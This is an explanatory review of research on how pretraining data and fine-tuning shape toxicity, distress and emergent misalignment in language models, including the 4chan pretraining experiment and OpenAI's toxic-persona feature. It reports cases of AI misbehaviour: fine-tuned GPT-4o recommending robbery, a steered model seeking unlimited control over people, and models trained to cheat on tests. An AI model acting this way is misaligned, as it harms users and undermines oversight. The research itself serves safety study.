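In the eight-round puzzles, more than 70% of the conversations with Google's Gemma-3-27B reached high frustration, compared with less than 1% for models from other companies. One Gemma reply read "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and the worst ended in broken sentences and rows of crying emojis. Google's Gemini models were also prone to frustration, but their replies stayed coherent.

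Gemma's frustration did not rise from round to round when the user wrote "Continue" or "Okay" instead of rejecting its answers. When the user still rejected them but Gemma's earlier replies were removed from its context, about 14% of its replies on the puzzles showed high frustration by the fifth round, compared with about 80% normally. Gemma's distress is thus partly a response to its own text. A base model would do something similar, because a frustrated reply makes it more likely that the next reply also comes from a frustrated writer.

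### Comparing base and tuned models by prefilling

Base models are not trained to hold such conversations, so Soligo and colleagues used prefilling. The researcher writes the beginning of a reply, and the model has to continue it. This gives base and tuned models the same context and makes it clear to the base model what kind of text comes next. The procedure had five steps:

1. They chose 20 highly frustrated replies from tuned Gemma, ten to puzzles and ten to other questions.
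2. They cut each reply at the first emotional expression. They also cut the puzzle replies after 20 tokens, while the tone was still neutral.
3. Claude Sonnet paraphrased the remaining text, to make it less recognisable as Gemma's style.
4. The base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 32B and OLMo 3 32B each wrote 50 continuations of every opening.
5. The judge scored only the continuations.

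The base models expressed fairly similar levels of frustration. On puzzles, their average frustration never exceeded 1.5. On other questions, where the openings already contained some emotion, it ranged from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo. On these questions, 14% of base OLMo's continuations showed high frustration, compared with 8% of base Gemma's and 5% of base Qwen's.

Tuning then lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo and raised it in Gemma. From the neutral openings, tuned Gemma reached high frustration in 6% of continuations and base Gemma in 2%. Tuned Qwen and tuned OLMo never did. The base model's tendency was thus a poor guide to the tuned model's. Base OLMo expressed the most distress of the base models on the non-puzzle questions, but tuned OLMo was among the calmest of the tuned models.

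The gap between 6% and 2% is less certain than it would seem from the sample size, because a few openings could account for most of it. Each model produced 50 continuations for each of ten openings, so the percentages correspond to about 30 and 10 of 500 continuations. The increase in the other conditions, however, makes chance a less likely explanation.

Prefilling could also exaggerate the gap between the tuned models. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that larger tuned models predict the next token with more confidence when they continue their own text than when they continue another model's, while base models show almost no such difference. The openings came from Gemma, and the paraphrasing changed only the last reply in each conversation, so tuned Gemma was continuing something close to its own writing, while tuned Qwen and OLMo were not. This can't fully explain the gap, because OLMo and a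 newer Qwen model also wrote calm replies in full conversations they had written themselves.

The claim about the base models depends entirely on prefilling. Like Claude's base model, they may have been trained on chatbot transcripts, so 2% can't be taken as the rate for ordinary human writing. But the experiment does establish fairly well that post-training can increase a tendency instead of suppressing it. Soligo and colleagues could not identify the cause because Google has not published enough about Gemma's post-training.

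### A repair with 280 pairs

Soligo and colleagues reduced the distress by training Gemma on pairs of calm and frustrated replies. To get the calm replies, they added reassuring sentences to the puzzle prompts, such as a reminder that proving a puzzle impossible is also a win, and kept the calmest results. They then removed the reassurance from the prompts and paired each of 280 calm replies with a frustrated reply to the same puzzle. One pass of DPO over these pairs cut Gemma's rate of high frustration from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over the tests. The effect extended to questions unrelated to puzzles, and Gemma's scores on mathematics, science and reasoning tests did not fall.

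Reassurance alone was less effective, as 10.5% of replies to the reassuring prompts still showed high frustration. Ordinary fine-tuning on 650 calm replies didn't work, and a variant with replies in the style of an enthusiastic teacher made things slightly worse. The fine-tuned models wrote much longer replies, over 1,000 words on some puzzles compared with about 450 before. Since the judge scores only the most negative passage, longer replies have more chances to score high. DPO left the length almost unchanged. It may work better because each of its training pairs includes a frustrated reply, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks.

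Soligo and colleagues also checked whether DPO had only taught Gemma to hide its frustration. They measured how strongly the middle layers represented about 1,200 emotion words. On the same frustrated conversations, the readings for negative emotions peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above normal in the original model and about 0.5 in the DPO-trained model. Training only the layers from the 40th onwards had little effect, while training layers 30 to 35 alone worked nearly as well as training all of them. The change therefore affects earlier processing as well as the final choice of words, although a measure based on emotion words could miss frustration that takes another form.

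DPO made Gemma much less likely to start an extremely frustrated reply, but it worked much less well once a reply was already frustrated. Soligo and colleagues took extremely frustrated replies, removed the last 200 tokens and let each model continue. The DPO-trained Gemma still wrote highly frustrated text in 38% of its continuations, less often than the original tuned model but about as often as base Gemma.

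## Pretraining runs with more or less toxic text

Researchers can test how toxic text affects a base model by pretraining several models on different amounts of it. The most detailed experiment of this kind is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, by Kenneth Li (not the Li who tested English DPO in 17 languages) and three colleagues at Harvard. The team started from the finding that DPO bypasses a model's toxic vectors and leaves them in place. They argued that if later training can't remove the representation of toxicity, developers might do better to strengthen it in pretraining, so that later methods can act on it more precisely.

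### Superposition and entanglement

The argument depends on the superposition hypothesis, which Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022. OLMo-1B, the model in the team's main experiment, has activations with 1,024 dimensions, so at most 1,024 directions can all be at right angles to each other. Web text surely varies in more ways than that. According to the hypothesis, networks represent the extra features by using directions that overlap.

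Overlap between directions makes steering less precise. Suppose the directions for toxicity and sport have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Subtracting 4 units along the toxicity direction also moves the activation 2 units away from sport, and the model may get worse at writing about football.

The Harvard team define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

*E*ᵢ = the largest |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*

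Here *v*ᵢ is the unit vector for feature *i*. Opposite directions also interfere, because adding one subtracts the other, so the absolute value is needed.

Take three directions in a plane. If they lie at 0°, 60° and 120°, each has an entanglement of cos 60° = 0.5. If the first stays at 0° and the others move to 80° and 100°, the entanglement of the first falls to cos 80° ≈ 0.17. The other two are now only 20° apart, so theirs rises to 0.94. One feature has become easier to steer at the expense of the others. They can't all improve without limit, because with *N* directions in *M* dimensions (and *N* larger than *M*), the highest entanglement is always at least

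√( (*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*) )

For three directions in a plane this gives 0.5, the evenly spaced case.

The team expected rare features to be more entangled than common ones, and tested this on artificial text from three cyclic Markov chains. In a cyclic chain, each token leads to the next until the sequence returns to its start. One chain might run A, B, C, D and back to A, and another A, C, B, D and back to A. Each chain produced four distinct sequences, and the team counted each sequence as a feature, for a total of 12. They trained small transformers with a four-dimensional residual stream on this text. For 12 features in four dimensions, the formula gives a minimum of 0.43.

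One of the three chains supplied less text than the other two. The team varied its share and trained ten models on each mixture. Features from the two common chains had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features from the rare chain were more entangled, but the difference shrank quickly as the chain's share of the text grew.

The analogy with toxicity is loose. The 12 sequences have no meaning in common, whereas insults are unpleasant, so it makes sense for a model to represent toxicity near negative valence. Training on more toxic text would not necessarily remove that overlap.

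### Adding 4chan to clean text

For the main experiment, the Harvard team trained OLMo-1B from scratch on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, so a lack of ordinary text could not explain any harm. They raised the share of 4chan from 0% to 25% in steps of 5 points and trained two models with different random seeds for each share. They trained each model on between 20.1 and 25.7 billion tokens, about a hundredth of the number used for the published OLMo-7B.

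To test whether the representation of toxicity had changed, the team used 8,960 texts from ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful statements about minorities, many of which contain no swearing. They trained a probe on each attention head, one of the units that make up the attention part of a layer. The probes were more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan than in the one with none (*p* = 0.0002). The difference is small, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18, presumably in percentage points. The 25% model also had more heads with unusually high accuracy, which may matter more, since the team later steered only the best heads.

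The test behind the *p*-value appears to treat the heads as its sample, so it shows only that the heads of two particular models differ. Whether the gap would reappear after retraining depends on how much models vary between training runs, and two runs per mixture are too few to estimate that variation.

The team also trained probes on the Jigsaw comments and listed the 50 tokens closest to the best probe's direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 25% model, a gap that could be due to chance. Most tokens on both lists are fragments with no clear meaning, such as "buf" and "oly". The 25% model's list includes "stupid" and "worst" but also "Jew" and "Jews", so the direction may partly track which groups a text is about.

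Both tests compare the 0% and 25% models, but the best steering results come from the 10% model. The team did not measure entanglement in OLMo. The claim that toxic text made the toxicity direction less entangled therefore rests on the artificial chains, a small gain in probe accuracy and the steering results.

### How much text a direction needs

The model trained only on C4 also had a usable toxicity direction. Strong steering along it lowered the toxicity of the model's continuations of ToxiGen prompts from 41.4 to 19.8 on a scale of 0 to 100. C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities, but this filter doesn't remove contempt expressed in ordinary words.

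Research on factual knowledge suggests that a direction may need little text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as that between a country and its capital. For each relation, they approximated the model's path from subject to answer with a linear map:

*o* ≈ *W* *s* + *b*

Here *s* is the activation at the subject ("France") in a middle layer, and *o* is the final activation, from which the model predicts the answer ("Paris"). They calculated *W* and *b* from eight examples. If the map is good, a researcher can use it to edit the activation for France so that the model answers "Tokyo". Merullo and colleagues call the success rate of these edits "causality".

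Causality was higher for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together more often in the training text (*r* = 0.82). It averaged more than 0.9 once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (a model of similar size) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, whose training could be followed, it made no difference whether pairs reached the threshold early or late. A model can still answer correctly below the threshold. OLMo-7B matched stars with their constellations correctly 84% of the time, although causality was only 0.44 and each pair had appeared together about 21 times.

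If the threshold of 4,000 also held for toxicity, a model like the Harvard team's would need one toxic example in every five million tokens to form the direction. Almost any web corpus has far more, so a filter would have to be nearly perfect to prevent it. But Merullo and colleagues studied only facts, for which one can count pairs of names, and toxicity has no such pairs. They also observed frequencies without changing them, so something else that varies with frequency could be causing the directions to form.

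### Steering and post-training after toxic pretraining

The Harvard team then steered the models away from toxicity at 30 attention heads, using three strengths. They also tried prompting the models for respectful text. Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, and a rise of 0.07 means the model gives the correct next token about 7% less probability.

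| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only, polite prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| C4 only, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 only, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, polite prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
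| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without any intervention, the 4chan model is more toxic than the C4 model, scoring 49.5 against 41.4 on ToxiGen. Steering reverses the order. Strong steering damages any model, so the two should be compared at similar loss. The 4chan model with weak steering scores 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, which is better on both measures than the C4 model with medium steering, at 28.3 and 2.72.

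The 4chan model's advantage nearly disappears on RealToxicityPrompts. The same two rows have scores of 20.4 and 20.1, so the 4chan model's main gain is a slightly lower loss. With strong steering, the C4 model scores 13.3 at a loss of 2.88, about the same as the 4chan model with medium steering (14.3 at 2.85). The team trained its attention-head probes on ToxiGen, which may explain the larger benefit there if the steering directions came from those probes.

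The losses also fit the entanglement theory poorly. Steering along a less entangled direction should do less damage, but medium steering raised the loss by 0.23 in the 4chan model and 0.12 in the C4 model, and strong steering raised it by 0.61 and 0.28. The same setting may push the 4chan model harder, which would explain its larger increases. The steering results also have a simpler explanation. Much of the 4chan model's toxic training text came from a single forum with its own slang and format, so steering away from toxicity may mostly mean steering away from 4chan. Adding equally toxic text from many sources would test this.

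With steering, toxicity fell as the share of 4chan in the pretraining data rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares, though it stayed below that of the C4 model. The 25% model, whose probes were more accurate than the C4 model's, was therefore harder to steer than the 10% model. The experiment with artificial chains does not predict the rebound in toxicity.

The most relevant result for assistants comes from a smaller part of the paper, which is close to an ideal test of reuse. The team gave all the models the same general post-training, using fine-tuning on instructions and answers, and DPO on UltraFeedback, a large set of preferred and rejected replies on many subjects.

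| Share of 4chan in pretraining | Fine-tuned on answers | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.0 | 29.7 |
| 5% | 26.2 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 25.8 | 13.0 |
| 15% | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 20% | 26.4 | 16.0 |

These are scores on RealToxicityPrompts. Fine-tuning on answers left only small differences between the models. After DPO, the model trained without 4chan data was the most toxic, scoring more than twice as high as the 10% model. ToxiGen scores show the same pattern with a smaller gap (38.9 against 27.5). As with the distress that Soligo and colleagues measured, the base model's behavior is a poor predictor of the assistant's. DPO may work better on the 4chan models because it can act on a clearer representation of toxicity, but the team did not examine the models' internal representations after DPO.

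These results come from one small model design and one extreme source of toxic text. Only Perspective API, which has known biases, scored the output. A further test, using attacks meant to trick models into harmful replies, is inconclusive. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 10% model, but with only 200 prompts the difference could be due to chance.

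### What filtering does to toxicity

Most developers filter toxic text out of pretraining data. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the effects in a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters. They used Perspective API to score the documents in a version of C4 for toxicity and removed those above a threshold. The mildest filter removed 2% of the documents and the strictest removed 39%.

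Models trained on more strictly filtered text wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. The worse recognition is indirect evidence that filtering also weakened the models' encoding of toxicity. The strictest filter lowered performance on general question answering by 2.7% on average. The models best at recognising toxicity were trained with an inverse filter, which removed the 8% of documents with the lowest toxicity scores.

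Filtering the training data for quality, by keeping text that resembled Wikipedia, books and selected websites, made the models write more toxic text. Books may be part of the reason. Longpre and colleagues found that books were among the most toxic sources in the Pile, another training dataset, and that leaving them out reduced toxic output by about 6%.

A filter also leaves the model with less text, which alone could explain the loss of ability. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) separates the two effects in very small models. Removing all toxic sentences, 3.4% of the text, reduced the models' social bias considerably and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance as much but reduced bias less. The smaller amount of text therefore explains the loss of performance, and the missing toxicity explains much of the drop in social bias, which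 is not the same as a drop in insulting language.

Developers can also keep the content of toxic text without training the model to imitate it. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes using a language model to find and rewrite toxic passages in the training text, which lowered GPT2-XL's probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much each training token contributes to toxic output and suppresses the effect of the largest contributors during training, which reduced toxicity up to tenfold. Neither result shows whether the toxicity direction changed.

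In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared deleting harmful web text with rewriting it, using models of 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and pretrained models on different selections of it. All models then had the same kind of instruction tuning, which included safety examples. The models were then fine-tuned on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Finally, the researchers measured how often the models complied with harmful requests.

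| Pretraining text | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (rating 0) | 43.8% |
| With harmful text rewritten to explain the risks | 33.6% |
| With refusals of harmful requests added | 25.1% |
| With texts on moral education added | 20.0% |

Keeping only the safest text made the final model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The lower figures in the table are weaker evidence for that idea, because refusals and moral lessons also teach the desired behaviour directly.

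*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same methods but varied when they began, training the models only on safe text until then. With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, and the safest were those whose interventions began after 20% or 60% of pretraining.

Sam and colleagues also trained probes to separate safe from unsafe text. The separation was clearest when the interventions began at the start of pretraining, especially if they included a special tag that marked unsafe passages. Those models were the safest when the researchers used the tag during generation to drop candidate texts that the model was likely to follow with it, but not under ordinary sampling. The 4chan models show a similar pattern, in which a clearer representation of harmful text did not make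 a model behave better by itself but helped methods that use the representation.

### Filtering knowledge and filtering text about AI

Filtering has worked much better against dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strongest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. On test questions that the models could not guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 34.7% (guessing gives 25%). General abilities did not suffer. The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on it.

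O'Brien and colleagues asked why filtering worked here but failed in Maini and colleagues' experiment. They attacked two of Maini and colleagues' models with harmful requests. The model trained on filtered text was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the one trained on unfiltered text, and it was much more vulnerable to prompts that began with examples of compliance. They hypothesized that filters can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training text, but not propensities such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge.

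*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* cites other research in which refusal directions shifted considerably during post-training but truthfulness directions did not.

The hypothesis fits what base models do with prompts. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer biology questions when the prompt included a text with the answer, so even missing knowledge can come from the prompt. A hostile tone is much easier to supply, since a few rude sentences are enough. This may be why 23% of harmless prompts still led to toxic text after Gehman and colleagues trained a model on non-toxic text. Some toxic text does depend on knowledge, however. A model that has never seen a rare slur is unlikely to write it, so a filter could probably keep a model from using obscure slurs but not from expressing contempt.

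In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) applied similar filters to text about AI to test whether stories and articles about dangerous AI make models behave dangerously. They trained one 6.9-billion-parameter model on ordinary web text and another on the same kind of text without most discussion of AI. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. They then told each model that it was an AI and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. The artificial documents covered some of these situations but not others.

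| Base model | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced bad choices, but adding good examples reduced them far more. Adding bad examples had little effect, and none in situations they didn't cover. With two options, random choice gives 50%, so the models in the first and third rows had at most a weak preference. Tice and colleagues trained each model once, so small differences could be chance.

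All four models then went through the same fine-tuning and DPO. Afterwards, the model trained with added bad examples made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the 4chan experiment.

The studies for and against filtering are mostly compatible because they measure different things. Longpre and colleagues found that base models trained on less toxic text generate less of it, and the unsteered models in the 4chan experiment show the same pattern. Training on more toxic text has an advantage only after steering, prompting or post-training. O'Brien and colleagues succeeded in using filtering to limit what a model knows, but they don't expect that success to carry over to toxicity. Maini and colleagues' result on deletion is about whether models comply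 with harmful requests, which they can do in polite language.

The timing of the bad text may matter as much as the amount. When Tice and colleagues added documents about badly behaved AI only in the last tenth of pretraining, the base model's rate of bad choices rose to 67%. It rose to 74% when they added the documents at the very end. Some of the increase remained after post-training. The Harvard team describe only the share of 4chan in their mixtures and did not vary when it appeared in training, so their result doesn't show that toxic text is harmless late in pretraining.

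## Narrow fine-tuning that brings out a toxic persona

Post-training can also make a model malicious by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a good test of reuse because the training examples contain insecure code but no malicious characters.

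In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for what causes the malice inside GPT-4o. They first showed that fine-tuning on code isn't the only way to bring it out. GPT-4o wrote 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested them on 44 other prompts. Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and no set of correct answers did. For example, when a user needed money quickly, the original GPT-4o suggested freelance work, while the copy trained on wrong car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

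Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows an intent to harm or control people, or promotes illegal or unethical acts. Such an answer can be polite, so the misalignment rate doesn't measure how often answers are insulting.

### Ranking two million features

To see what fine-tuning had changed, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model while it read pretraining documents. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which 64 are active on any token. They then applied it to the chat model before and after the bad-advice training and calculated how much each feature *i* had risen on the test conversations:

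Δᵢ = (mean activation of *i* after fine-tuning) − (mean activation of *i* before)

They averaged this rise over nine misaligned models and numbered the features by rank, so feature 10 had the tenth-largest rise.

A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 features whose activation rose most, using the same strength for all. They kept the 40 that made it most misaligned and, for each one, looked for the highest strength at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Ten of them had strong effects. Adding any of the ten made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned.

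| Feature | Text that activates it most |
|---|---|
| 10 | Toxic speech, dysfunctional relationships |
| 89 | Satire that recommends reckless or unethical schemes |
| 31 | Sarcasm and satire in reported speech |
| 55 | Sarcasm in fan fiction and comic dialogue |
| 340 | Sarcastic accounts of the opposite of common sense |
| 274 | Conflict in fan fiction |
| 401 | Mixed fiction and narration |
| 249 | Understatement in fiction |
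| 269 | Scathing reviews |
| 573 | First-person narrative |

Feature 10, which the team call the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. In web text it responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters. Examples include a transcript of German airmen in the Second World War laughing about the houses they had shot at, and a report on an award for the year's most sexist remarks. These passages contain hardly any swearing, and the feature often responds most strongly to ordinary words. It seems to track what kind of person is speaking over a long stretch of text, which makes it quite different from the toxicity direction that Yang and colleagues built from five swear words. When the team added feature 10 to GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character and, when offered a single wish, asked for unlimited control over everyone's lives.

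The sarcasm features are less sinister, but it makes sense that training on bad advice would raise them, since people who write deliberately terrible advice are often joking. Training on obvious errors mostly raised features 31 and 55, and the resulting models gave more absurd or satirical answers. Training on subtle errors raised the understatement feature instead. Feature 10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not get more facts wrong, while feature 31 did produce factual errors.

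### Why wrong advice would favour a villain

The picture of a model as a mixture of possible writers, from Kang and colleagues, suggests why training might raise such features. Suppose a villain has a 0.1% share in the mixture and gives a certain piece of bad advice half the time, while a helpful writer gives it 0.1% of the time. The model then gives this advice with a probability of

0.001 × 0.5 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.15%

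Training could teach the helpful writer thousands of separate errors, or it could raise the villain's share to 20%. The second change lifts the probability of a wrong answer about cars to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.001 ≈ 10% without teaching the model anything about cars. It would also make bad answers more likely on other subjects, such as banking, because the villain gives bad advice on those too.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this shortcut by adding feature 10 to the original GPT-4o, without any training, and measuring how well the model predicted the answers in each dataset. Its predictions improved on all the sets of wrong advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice rewards better predictions, and strengthening the feature is a direct way to get them.

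The feature's activation also rises before the model's behaviour changes. The team trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers, always 6,000 in total. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only once 75% of the answers were bad. Feature 10 was already substantially more active at 5%, or 300 bad examples, when the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, which also scored zero. Developers could use this measurement as an early warning, but the results also show that a more active persona feature doesn't necessarily produce a worse answer.

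Training the insecure-code model further on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to roughly 0.1%. (The paper gives 35 training steps of four examples each, while the accompanying post, OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), gives 30, which matches the figure of 120.) Training it on correct health advice instead, which is unrelated to code, reduced misalignment to 0.5%. After the health training, however, feature 10 was still above its original level, and the model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. This resembles the bypass that Lee and colleagues found in GPT-2 after DPO.

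### The same search in four open models

GPT-4o's weights are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these measurements on it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran a similar search on four open models. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, and another copy on good answers from the same field. They then ranked features by how much they differed between the two copies. This is better than comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because any change that comes from training on the subject itself cancels out.

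The researchers picked 25 to 39 features per model from the 200 with the largest rises in each field, choosing those whose descriptions suggested themes such as jailbreaks, deception and sarcasm. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make an assistant ignore its rules.) They steered the models with these features and counted misaligned answers, again allowing at most 10% incoherent ones. Of the 126 features, 25 caused misalignment.

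| Model | Highest rate after fine-tuning | Strongest feature | Rate when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | Requests for an uncensored or evil assistant | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | Moralising about gender roles | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | The end justifies the means | 16.3% |

Steering with one feature had a larger effect than fine-tuning in the two Gemma models and a smaller effect in the other two. Each rate comes from only eight questions, each answered 30 times, so small differences between rates are unreliable.

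Pushing a model hard in any direction might make it misbehave, so Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model, taken from the same lists of features that had risen. At their best strength, these caused misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. The reported averages cover Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen, so the most striking result, 62% in Gemma 3, has no such baseline. But the random features did so little in the other models that an effect this large is unlikely to be a side effect of steering in general. The average for the chosen features is also low, because most features that look villainous and rise during bad training do little by themselves.

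One of the Gemma 3 features that affected misalignment is labeled "informal expressive register" and promotes words such as "sarcastic", "angrily" and "emoji". Adding it caused misalignment in 11.7% of answers, and subtracting it lowered the rate in the model trained on bad medical advice from 35% to 12.5%. Style and malice may therefore be linked in the model, which fine-tuning on profanity can test more directly.

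Fine-tuning also weakened some features, including ones for refusals, empathy and the model's description of itself as an assistant. Strengthening these again reduced misalignment about as well as subtracting the villain features. In Llama, boosting a feature for claims about being an assistant cut misalignment after the medical training from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* similarly describes persona features that drive misalignment and features for explaining and giving advice that protect against it.

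### Tracing the features to web text

To find out what kind of pretraining text these features come from, Vetter and colleagues next ranked one million web pages, spread evenly over 24 topics, by how strongly they activated each of 23 features on average. Profiles of fictional villains and accounts of domination and abuse often ranked high. The sarcasm and jailbreak features responded to a wider range of text that had a mocking tone or dealt with getting around restrictions. Many of the pages were political blogs or fan sites.

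If the models learned villainous personas from such pages, fine-tuning them on more of these pages might bring those personas out. The team selected 1,000 pages for each of three features and used a language model to clean up the formatting and write a question that each page could answer. They also made a synthetic version by giving GPT-4o-mini only the subject of each page and having it write a new question and answer. As a control, GPT-4o-mini did the same with random pages. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples at the same learning rate, with the share of incoherent answers in brackets.

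| Training text | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written pages | 2.3% (73%) | 4.6% (32%) |
| Synthetic answers based on those pages | 6.3% (16%) | 10.4% (10%) |
| Synthetic answers based on random pages | 3.8% (9%) | 4.0% (9%) |

The human-written pages mostly made the models incoherent. With gentler training, the Gemma models stayed coherent, but fewer than 1% of their answers were misaligned. The synthetic answers caused misalignment, and one model's pages also caused it in the other model. Random pages had a weaker effect, so the subject matter contributed, but it wasn't enough without the right form.

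Wang and colleagues had seen something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong solutions to maths problems and on insecure code, all written by people. The models that stayed coherent gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time, and the activation of feature 10 hardly rose. Vetter and colleagues know of no case in which supervised training on human-written text has caused emergent misalignment.

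This finding is hard to reconcile with the simple version of reuse, in which a villain learned from web text returns as soon as the model is trained on more of that text. It is compatible with a slightly different version, in which the model learns during pretraining to write villains where they fit the document. Training on web pages as answers may then only teach it to write more web pages, while training on fluent answers in an assistant's voice could teach it that the assistant is the villain. Vetter and colleagues suggest this, but their experiment doesn't separate the form of an answer from the fact that a language model wrote it. To separate the two, people would have to write 1,000 villainous answers in the style of an assistant.

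Another, more mundane explanation is that human-written text is harder for a model to imitate than text from a similar model, so training on it changes the model more and does more damage. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite four of the human datasets as lightly as possible, and models trained on the rewrites were both more coherent and less misaligned. Incoherent answers can't count as misaligned, so heavy damage could also hide some misalignment.

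### One villain or several

Different bad datasets seem at first to have similar effects inside a model. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting an emergently misaligned model's average activation on aligned answers from its average activation on misaligned ones. Wang and colleagues report that adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, while removing it made many other misaligned models better behaved. The directions from models trained on different bad advice mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8, which would be surprising if each training run had created its toxic persona from scratch.

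However, the datasets were similar in form, since all of them had a user asking for advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with code and with unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the advice and the tastes as small programs, without changing the content. The table gives the cosine similarity between the misalignment directions of two fine-tuned copies of the same model, averaged over layers.

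| Model | First training set | Second training set | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice | Unusual tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice | Medical advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Medical advice | Unusual tastes as code | −0.12 |

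The directions from chat-format datasets are similar whatever the subject, but they mostly differ from the directions from code datasets. When the team removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment went up. Changing only a dataset's format reduced misalignment by about half on average.

So there is no single misalignment direction that every fine-tuned model shares. This is compatible with feature 10 rising in all of OpenAI's misaligned models, including those trained on code, because two directions can contain the same feature and differ in everything else. For example, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) have the same first coordinate, but their cosine similarity is 0.1.

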